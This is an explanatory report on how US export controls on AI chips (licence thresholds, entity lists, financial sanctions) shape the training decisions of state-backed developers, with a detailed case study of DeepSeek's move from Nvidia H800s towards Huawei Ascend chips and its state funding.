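# How AI chip export controls affect the training decisions of state-backed developers

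## The rules, the developers and the stages of training

Export controls on AI chips require exporters to get a government licence before they ship powerful processors, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The United States introduced the main controls in October 2022 to target China and has rewritten them several times since. Parts of these rules also apply to Russia and the Gulf monarchies, and Russia faces financial sanctions that cut its companies off from Western money. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and training a large model takes thousands.

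The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. In its revision of the controls, the bureau (2023) argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve weapons design, battlefield decisions, surveillance and cyber attacks, and that China wants the chips for those purposes. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) accept that controls make computing power more expensive and harder to get in the short term, but doubt that the gap will last. They point to Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the machines out of America and continental Europe. The dispute depends largely on what developers do when they can't get the chips they want. It also depends on whether the aim is denial, which removes the means to train a model,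 or coercion, which tries to make a leader choose to stop.

### Three kinds of state backing

A state-backed developer is an AI developer that a government owns, funds in significant part, or directs through official instructions. The Russian state owns half the shares plus one in Sberbank, the bank that trains the GigaChat models. Zhipu, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models, received state funding in 2025 from city-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, while its founders continued to run it. DeepSeek is an example of direction. It grew out of a private hedge fund and had no known state shareholder when it became famous, but the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips.

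The form of state backing affects who chooses the chips and who bears the losses from a bad choice. A state that owns a developer appoints its board, approves its large purchases and can cover its losses, so the choice of chip can follow national policy even if that makes the models worse. When a state fund holds only a minority stake, managers still choose the chips, but they know that their next round of funding may depend on buying domestic hardware. When the state directs a private company, officials decide which chips are acceptable, while the company bears the cost of delays and failed runs. Such a company would probably comply on paper and keep its best Nvidia machines for its most important work.

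Direction is the loosest of these categories. Almost every Chinese technology company gets some official guidance, so counting all of it would make the term cover the whole industry. The sensible test is whether officials gave the developer instructions about its chips, models or customers.

### Which chips need a licence

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and excluding ordinary memory. It also had to reach 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic power, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. The first condition made some sense because large training runs depend on fast connections between chips, but it also meant that Nvidia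 could avoid the licence requirement by slowing only those connections.

The 2023 rule renamed the measure of power total processing performance, or TPP, and fixed how to compute it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the 2 is there because the industry counts this as two operations. A chip that can work at several bit lengths is rated by its highest score. Manufacturers may not use the inflated speeds they advertise for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zeros.

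Nvidia's H800 shows what this means in practice. Its sibling the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China under the 2022 rule, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits on ordinary dense data. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H800 has the same peak performance as the H100. Nvidia built it from practically the same chip but reduced the speed of its links and of its 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses (Del Sozzo and colleagues). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each, which is consistent with the 15,800 figure.

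The rule restricted only chips that reached both its limits, one on computing power and one on data transfer. The H800 had more than three times the computing power limit but was still legal because it stayed under the data transfer limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had lowered its chip-to-chip link from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the connection to the host server added roughly 128, for a total of 528.

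The 2023 rule dropped the link condition. From then on a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own, and the H800 needed a licence that Washington was not going to give. Smaller chips raised a new problem, since a buyer could string together many weak ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this by adding performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors). The thresholds for data-centre chips became:

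- a TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more;
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The last two groups had a less strict procedure. The exporter could notify the government in advance and ship if the government did not object within 25 days.

The density measure works because cutting a chip into pieces doesn't change its density. An H100 has a density of about 19. If it were cut into eight, each piece would have a TPP just under 2,000 and the same density, so every piece would still need a licence. The TPP falls below 1,600 only if the chip is cut into at least ten pieces, and the buyer then has at least ten times as many chips to wire together.

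Nvidia designed around this rule as well. Its H20 peaks at 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. Both numbers are just under a threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues count the H20 among the best chips Nvidia could export under the rules as they stood in January 2025.

| Chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip link (GB/s) | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
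|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The same study finds that, by TPP, Nvidia's strongest chip of 2025, the B300, was 3.54 times as powerful as the best chip exportable under the 2022 rule and 23.6 times as powerful as the best one exportable under the 2025 rules. In December 2025 Washington agreed to let approved customers buy the H200, and a licensing rule followed in January 2026. That brought the gap back to 3.54 times, because the H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H800, the best chip exportable under the 2022 rule.

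These ratios probably overstate the handicap in training. TPP uses a chip's highest score at any bit length, and the B300 scores highest at 4 bits, a precision that developers use far more for running models than for training them. At 8 bits, the study's figures for the B300 give a TPP of 36,000, and the ratios fall to about 2.3 and 15. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, TPP also leaves out the size and speed of a chip's memory, which often determine how well it runs models for users. In 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Those controls hurt Chinese chipmakers more than Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips, because Huawei's accelerators need such memory too.

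### Which buyers need a licence

The thresholds apply to a product and a destination. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo, and since 2023 officials have reviewed licence applications for that group with a presumption of denial. Exports to most Middle Eastern countries also need a licence, but the 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for them unless the buyer's parent company is in China or another D:5 country. Gulf developers therefore mainly have to negotiate over the licence.

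The Entity List names particular foreign organisations, and an exporter needs a licence to send them the goods specified in their entry, which for many entries means anything under US export jurisdiction. A listed developer may therefore be unable to buy a chip far below 1,600 TPP that an unlisted competitor can buy freely. Huawei has been on the list since May 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. The list doesn't forbid Americans to buy from a listed company.

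Subsidiaries have long been the weak point in the controls. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that a legally separate, unlisted subsidiary has not inherited its parent's restrictions. In September 2025 the Bureau issued an Affiliates Rule to change that. It covers any foreign company in which listed parties together own half or more, so stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies are enough. Control without ownership, for instance through board seats, doesn't trigger it. The rule was in force for about six weeks before the US suspended it in November 2025 in exchange for a pause in China's restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The current suspension ends on 10 January 2027, according to the law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

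Advanced chips are an exception to this leniency. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another D:5 country, wherever the buyer is located and whether or not it is listed. For example, a Chinese company's branch in Singapore can't lawfully order H100s without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. Exporters were apparently still unsure about the requirement in May 2026, when the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it still applied but let legitimate data-centre operators keep using machines they already had.

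US controls can also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, they cover a foreign-made chip if it meets certain conditions and its maker used specified American technology, software or equipment, as practically every leading-edge factory does. When a Chinese company designs an accelerator above the thresholds and asks the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make it, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it. This pushes Chinese designers towards factories in China, but the same body of rules denies those factories the best manufacturing equipment. In May 2025 the Bureau also warned that using Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" US rules. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises the accompanying advice to check with the supplier that all the required authorisations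 exist. The warning has little force inside China but matters more to a Gulf developer that wants to keep buying from Nvidia.

### Financial levers

Financial measures affect the money used to buy chips and the willingness of others to handle that money. They don't refer to TPP or any particular chip.

Blocking sanctions, the harshest kind, freeze a target's assets within American reach and forbid Americans to deal with it. They automatically cover any company at least half owned by blocked parties, a test the Bureau borrowed for its Affiliates Rule. The United States imposed them on Sberbank in April 2022. A blocked developer can't pay an American cloud company or sign a contract with an American supplier, even for goods that need no export licence.

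A ban on investing in blacklisted firms is much narrower. Americans may not buy the publicly traded shares or bonds of certain Chinese companies that Washington links to the military or to surveillance, but the ban doesn't prohibit other business with them. Washington added SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, to the blacklist in December 2021, days before its shares were due to start trading in Hong Kong. SenseTime delayed the sale, found other investors and went public before the end of the month. This kind of ban may do little to a state-backed developer beyond raising its cost of capital.

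Limits on outbound investment also cover private money, including venture capital and joint ventures. A US Treasury rule in force since January 2025 forbids Americans to fund Chinese developers of certain AI systems and requires them to report investments in others. One test is the size of the training run. Americans may not invest if the run exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and must notify the Treasury if it exceeds 10²³. In theory, this gives a developer that wants American money a reason to keep its runs small, though a developer with state funds can ignore it.

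Since December 2023 the United States has also threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar system if they handle significant transactions for Russia's war economy. In June 2024 it widened the threat to cover dealings with most blocked Russian parties, including Sberbank. If a bank in China or the Emirates gets a Russian order to pay for servers, the fee is tiny compared with the value of its dollar business, so it has good reason to refuse or stall, whatever the servers contain. Sellers notice this and ask for higher prices, so the buyer may pay more and wait longer even for a chip that no rule covers.

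### Why pre-training suffers most

A language model goes through three stages that put different demands on hardware. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers show the model good examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

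Pre-training is a single job spread over thousands of chips. Each chip processes its share of a batch of text and computes how the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, should change. The chips must combine their results before the next step can begin, so a slow link between them delays the whole cluster. If the model is too large for one chip, the chips also exchange intermediate results within each step.

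Suppose a training step takes 1 second of arithmetic plus 0.3 seconds of data exchange between chips that can't overlap with other work. Nvidia cut the link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second for the H800, which would stretch the 0.3 seconds to 0.675. The step would then take 1.675 seconds instead of 1.3, so the run would last 29% longer even though the chips do arithmetic just as fast. The 0.3 is made up for illustration, and good engineering can run much of the exchange during the arithmetic. Weaker chips also make the problem worse indirectly, because a developer needs more of them, which leads to more exchanges and more breakdowns.

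Inference has no such bottleneck. One server or a small group can answer a request without waiting for the rest of the data centre, and memory speed is often the limit when a model generates text. The H20 has fast memory, though its arithmetic is slow, so it handles inference far better than its TPP suggests. Post-training lies in between. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which a developer can do on scattered or inferior machines, but updating the model still takes a tightly connected cluster.

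This point concerns chip quality. A shortage of chips hurts all of a developer's work, and a developer with a popular product may notice it first in inference, where demand grows with every new user.

### Two formulas

Two approximations make it possible to check developers' claims about their runs. The size of a training run, counted in single arithmetic operations or FLOP, is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

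For each token, making a prediction takes 2 operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the corrections takes about 4 more. The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. It leaves out some of the work of handling long texts. It also leaves out failed runs and small experiments, which can add up to a lot, so a developer's figure for its final run covers only part of the computing used to develop the model.

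How long the run takes follows from the hardware:

run time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × share of time running)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic, and the last term allows for crashes and repairs.

Training a hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens requires about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 2,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, running 90% of the time, this takes 58 days. If the 2022 rule limits the developer to the same number of H800s, the slower links in the example above reduce utilisation to 31% without software changes, and the run takes 75 days. If the 2023 rule limits it to H20s, the run takes about 13 months even at 40% utilisation, unless the developer can find about 13,400 chips to finish in the original 58 days.

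### What a developer can do when chips are short

Each response changes one or more terms in these formulas. A developer that sees a rule coming can raise its number of chips by stockpiling them before the rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited this risk as a reason for acting fast in 2022, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers hoard parts for future supercomputers. Stockpiling requires cash up front, which favours developers funded by a state or a rich parent company, and the stockpiled chips become outdated as better ones come out.

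A developer can redesign the model to activate fewer parameters per token, or rewrite the software to raise chip utilisation. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work among them to make up for the slow links. This requires scarce engineering talent more than money, and the gains would remain if the controls were lifted.

A developer can switch to different chips. For a Chinese developer that mostly means Huawei's Ascend, which requires writing new software and accepting lower utilisation while engineers learn the hardware. Supply is also limited. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027.

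A developer that rents abroad uses chips in another country instead of working around the formulas. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded as the Biden administration was issuing new chip rules in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China without saying whether that included renting it computing time, as a lawyer explains in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and companies treated renting as permitted until a rule of November 2026 required licences for large volumes. A developer that buys chips illegally can keep them in its own building, but it pays a smuggler's price and gets no support from the manufacturer.

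If none of that is enough, the developer can train a smaller model or use fewer tokens, and accept a weaker result. It can also ration users through usage caps, higher prices or a delayed launch, and use the freed chips for training. Rationing loses revenue, but a government-owned developer can bear this loss for longer than a private company, provided the government cares more about the model than about who gets to use it.

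## DeepSeek's move from Nvidia chips towards Huawei's

In December 2024 DeepSeek trained and ran its models on Nvidia chips, with money from its founder's hedge fund. Two years later it had taken money from the state and was using Huawei chips to answer users and, reportedly, to train its next model. Export controls, official pressure and a general shortage of computing power each explain part of this change, but their effects are often hard to separate. The evidence is weaker for the later period. DeepSeek's engineers described the V3 model in detail, whereas nearly all the information about V5 comes from unnamed people.

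### How V3 coped with slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia made for China by slowing the links between chips to comply with the 2022 rule. Each server held eight chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, reports that the link inside a server has a theoretical speed of 200 gigabytes per second in each direction and reaches about 160 in practice. Between servers, each chip uses a network card that reaches about 40 gigabytes per second. Sending data to a chip in another server is therefore around four times slower than sending it to one in the same server.

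V3 is a mixture of experts. In most of its 61 layers, a small component called a router picks 8 out of 256 blocks of parameters, the "experts", to process each token, and a ninth expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

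This design reduces computation but requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token's data has to travel to its experts and back in nearly every layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the ratio of computation to communication as about 1 to 1. If the chips had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data, and a two-month run would have taken nearly four months.

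DeepSeek first limited each token to experts in at most four servers. Each token uses eight experts, which could otherwise be in eight different servers and require eight trips over the slow network. The token's data crosses the network once for each server, and the faster internal link passes it on to the right chips. DeepSeek also sends the outgoing data as 8-bit numbers (1 byte) instead of 16-bit ones (2 bytes), although the results still come back at 16 bits. Together, these changes reduce the worst-case network traffic for each number in a token's data from 8 × (2 + 2) = 32 bytes per layer to 4 × (1 + 2) = 12. The limit sometimes prevents the router from using the highest-scoring experts, so the cluster's wiring affects which experts the model uses.

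The remaining traffic still takes time, so DeepSeek overlapped it with computation. It divided the model's layers into 16 stages on different chips and passed small batches of text through them in sequence. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds in batches from both ends of the sequence, so a chip can calculate for one batch while another batch's data is in transit. This requires each chip to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of idle time in a training step of just under 20 seconds.

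On the H800, the processor units that do the arithmetic also have to handle communication between chips. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 units, or about 15%, for this work and wrote custom low-level code for them. These units forward data between the network and the internal link and add up the results that come back. DeepSeek's engineers clearly regard this as a waste of hardware, because they ask chipmakers to build a separate component for the job.

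DeepSeek also did most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, at a time when 16 bits were standard for large training runs. In theory this doubles a chip's speed, but it risks rounding errors because 8 bits can represent only a few distinct values and one very large number can force a coarse scale on all the others. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and regularly moved the running totals into more precise 32-bit storage. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the error measure that training is meant to reduce stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. Nvidia had not slowed the H800's 8-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek was shifting work from capabilities the 2022 rule had restricted to ones it had not.

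The controls probably shaped less of V3's design than is commonly claimed. The engineers do attribute one choice directly to the slower links. They avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations across several chips and needs very fast connections. But the tightest bottleneck was the network between servers, and Nvidia's standard H100 servers use network cards of the same speed. The French company Mistral, which faced no chip controls, released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023. A developer with H100s and a limited budget might well have built something like V3.

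The controls seem to have had a clearer effect on the number of chips. DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name the regulations, though US export controls are the obvious candidate. At the same efficiency, the full network would have trained V3 in a week, or trained a model with eight times as much computing in the same two months.

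### Checking the size of the run

The formula for training compute gives

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, which is 54 days on 2,048 chips. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second per chip

That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Zhao and colleagues report 39%. The difference comes from the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in a text, which the formula leaves out. With their figure of 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, the run comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the utilisation to 39%, as reported. (Against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, it is just under 20%.)

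The figures are consistent with each other, though they all come from DeepSeek and could still be false. Anyone who downloads the model can check its size, however, and 39% is an ordinary result for a well-run cluster. A company hiding a much larger run would also have had to invent plausible timings for each part of the training step.

DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million chip-hours is exactly its stated rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. The company apparently calculated the total by assuming a steady speed, in which case the figure leaves out any time lost to breakdowns.

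The widely quoted $5.6 million cost of training V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek states. It covers 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, including post-training and a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that a final run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a large model. If that ratio holds for V3, the whole programme took at least 14 million chip-hours, enough to occupy the 2,048 chips for more than nine months. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can reduce the computing its final run needs, as DeepSeek did, but it will also have to give up some earlier experiments.

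### The failed switch to Ascend

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that R1 was the same size as V3, used reinforcement learning heavily to improve its reasoning, and was on a par with OpenAI's o1. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek was also running its models for users on H800s at that point. The smallest group of machines it used to generate V3's answers had 320 chips, equal to 16% of the training cluster. The company's sudden popularity therefore created demand for the same kind of chip it needed for its next model.

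R1 also made DeepSeek important to the government. After its release, officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025, and DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them. According to The Decoder's summary of the account, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the team had persistent technical problems and never completed a successful training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and it missed a planned launch in May.

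The Financial Times's account of the failed runs relies on three unnamed people, which is weak evidence for a claim that both critics and supporters of the controls have used so much. The newspaper referred only to "training", so the runs could have failed in pre-training or in reinforcement learning. The account is still technically plausible. Industry sources told the newspaper that Chinese chips were behind Nvidia's in stability, connections between chips and software, and these weaknesses matter most when thousands of chips have to work in step.

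DeepSeek's earlier success probably made the switch harder. It had tuned V3 to the H800, down to the number of processor units that handled communication between chips, and very little of that low-level code would have been useful on an Ascend. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, had no built-in support for the 8-bit format that DeepSeek trained in. The company would have had to rebuild its methods on unfamiliar hardware while its competitors continued with theirs.

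It is also debatable whether the export controls caused the delay. DeepSeek still had enough Nvidia chips to train a model, since it returned to them, and it lost the months because it followed official advice. The controls influenced that advice, because Beijing would have had much less reason to promote an inferior chip if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's freely. The argument that the controls delayed R2 therefore depends on how Chinese officials respond to them.

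DeepSeek continued to prepare for Chinese hardware, adapting its training to chips that it couldn't yet buy. When it released V3.1 in August 2025, it announced that it had trained the model with UE8M0 FP8, a number format meant for a coming generation of Chinese chips. The Decoder notes that the change seemed to be for future compatibility and had little to do with efficiency.

### What V4 used Huawei's chips for

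DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller Flash. It announced that it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei promised support on its new Ascend 950 systems. These announcements don't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips, although many people took them to mean that.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek uses Huawei's chips for inference. On 1 December 2026 it published the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for the public. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the software was already handling large-scale user traffic for the V4.1-Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. Outsiders can now run the code and test its speed, but they can't reproduce the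 whole service. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* notes that this also needs a system for storing earlier text, load balancing and other parts. The traffic figures come from DeepSeek, which claims that half of requests get their first token within 277 milliseconds, with inputs that average 98,000 tokens.

DeepSeek's work on Huawei's Ascend 950DT resembled its earlier work on Nvidia's H800. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that the company raised each card's output from 2,469 tokens per second to about 6,800 by writing new communication software and spreading the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32. At the higher speed, DeepSeek needs only 36% as many cards to generate the same amount of text. The Ascend 950DT is weak in arithmetic but has fast memory and links, which text generation mostly depends on. The gain doesn't carry over to pre-training, where arithmetic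 matters most and Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by a much wider margin than in inference.

The evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for training is weaker. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. But, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out, "training" covers several stages, and Huawei did not specify which one it meant. The Reuters report would be correct even if DeepSeek had done all its pre-training on Nvidia chips and used Ascend only to generate answers for reinforcement learning and write practice material for new models. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think DeepSeek kept its Nvidia hardware for the most important runs. There are also claims that this hardware included Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, which Washington had not licensed for China.

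A separate project in Shenzhen added to the confusion in June 2026, when a research team announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) lists the team's members as Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen, but not DeepSeek. The team updated all the model's parameters, which is harder than the common shortcut of adjusting a small fraction.

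Judged by memory capacity alone, the claim is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that full training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameters, the planned changes to them and some running averages. For 1.6 trillion parameters that comes to about 26 terabytes, and a thousand 910Cs have 128 terabytes. But the only source is a social media post by the Shenzhen government, and James (2026) also treats it as a claim in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The press accounts give no running time, utilisation or test results. At most, the project shows that Huawei's engineers could post-train a large model on about a thousand of their own chips, which is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained V4.

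### The conflicting reports about V5

On 3 November 2026 the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported, citing several people in the supply chain, that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) also specifies pre-training and adds that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) also describes it as a plan. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), published a day after the original report, gives 2027 as the date for the move to full training.

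Later that month the Wall Street Journal went further, citing people familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascend chips. The article, which the Hindustan Times also carried, is the most recent account of the training, and it contradicts the 2027 date if both refer to the same thing.

The account that training is under way and the one that gives a date of 2027 may both be true. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek tries each new technique on small models, makes a few adjustments at large scale and only then starts one full run. An engineer could therefore be describing small models already training on Ascend, while a supplier is describing when the large cluster will be ready. The hardware schedule supports this reading, since the 950DT, the training version of Huawei's new chip, only became available in late 2026. Another possibility is that DeepSeek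 began the main run early on whatever chips it had.

The Journal's sources said that if DeepSeek succeeds in training V5 mainly on Huawei's hardware, it will show that Chinese chips can handle large-scale frontier training. Training "mainly" on Huawei's hardware could still involve Nvidia chips for the difficult parts. DeepSeek's announcement of DeepInfer on 1 December discussed only inference, though it would have been a natural occasion to mention a successful pre-training run. For now, one can say with some confidence only that DeepSeek has committed to retrying what reportedly failed with R2, using a better chip and with far more experience of Huawei's software.

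### How the state became an investor

High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, paid all of DeepSeek's costs until 2026. Liang had long turned outside investors away, but he changed his mind that spring. DeepSeek wanted investors' money for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne.

The first funding round closed in June at around 50 billion yuan, or just over $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang committed 20 billion yuan of his own, while the internet company Tencent was considering about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) puts the company's value at more than $50 billion, which made it China's most valuable AI start-up. Liang kept control by putting in so much himself,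 a point *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) also stresses.

DeepSeek never announced the funding round. The firmest evidence for it is a stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, which had to disclose that it had put 40 million yuan into a fund that bought a stake in DeepSeek. The fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of the company, which implies a total value of about 351 billion yuan. According to Reuters, the filing doesn't make clear what kind of shares the fund bought, so this is only an approximate price for the round.

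State investors reportedly supplied about 2% of that round. In October, DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more, over twice what it had planned in July. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, and the state's share of the money reportedly rose to 27%. The national AI fund, a central government investment vehicle, reportedly holds a stake with voting rights. This gives the government a formal say in the company for the first time, though nothing suggests that it can outvote Liang.

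DeepSeek was already moving towards Huawei's chips before it had any known state shareholder, so state investment probably didn't prompt the move. Officials urged the switch early in 2025, DeepSeek adapted V3.1 to future Chinese chips that August, and it had optimised V4 for Ascend by April 2026. The October round may have strengthened the commitment to train V5 on Ascend, since the reports about V5 followed within weeks.

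There is a better case that a shortage of computing power led DeepSeek to take state money. The controls make chips harder to get, which raises the amount of capital a Chinese developer needs. The Treasury rule on outbound investment makes it hard for American investors to supply that capital, leaving Chinese technology companies and the state. If this is right, the controls have pushed a private laboratory closer to the government whose use of AI they were supposed to limit. But OpenAI and Anthropic have raised far larger sums to pay for computing without facing any controls, so DeepSeek would presumably have needed outside money eventually even without them. The controls may have affected when it sought investment and who was willing to provide it.

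### The leaked transcript

Liang answered investors' questions for about four hours in a meeting that was meant to be private, and a transcript began to circulate online in July. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused its next funding round because Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public. The report suggests that a meeting took place and that somebody leaked an account of it, but it doesn't show that the circulating text is accurate or complete. The claims in the text remain unconfirmed.

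The transcript's most important claim concerns DeepSeek's hardware. Liang reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compared this four-to-one ratio with the chips' specifications and found it reasonable for inference but far too generous to Huawei for training. That makes the transcript only slightly more believable, since a forger could have consulted the same specifications.

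A fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips running only V4-Pro could realistically process an estimated 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, including the text that users submit. Running mostly V4-Flash, it could process 11 to 17 trillion. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services is estimated at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the fleet could plausibly have handled that demand and much of the post-training. These estimates don't show where DeepSeek pre-trained V4.

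By December these numbers looked out of date. TecnoAndroid, citing DeepSeek's official data, reports that the company's production clusters handle 155 trillion tokens a day. Based on the earlier estimates, 16,000 chips could not have handled nearly that many, even with the faster software. Either DeepSeek had many more chips by then, including Nvidia ones, or it counts tokens more generously, for example by including stored text that its machines don't have to process again. The leaked figure is therefore not a reliable measure of DeepSeek's present computing power.

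### Open weights and rationed users

DeepSeek publishes the weights (the trained parameters) of its main models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. It did this with V3 and, at the end of July 2026, with an improved V4-Flash. The policy suits a company that is short of chips, because other firms can serve the model on their own machines and DeepSeek's influence can grow without using up its own supply. Zhao and colleagues mention a setup that runs the whole of V3 on a server costing about $10,000 at nearly 20 tokens per second, which is slow but enough for one user.

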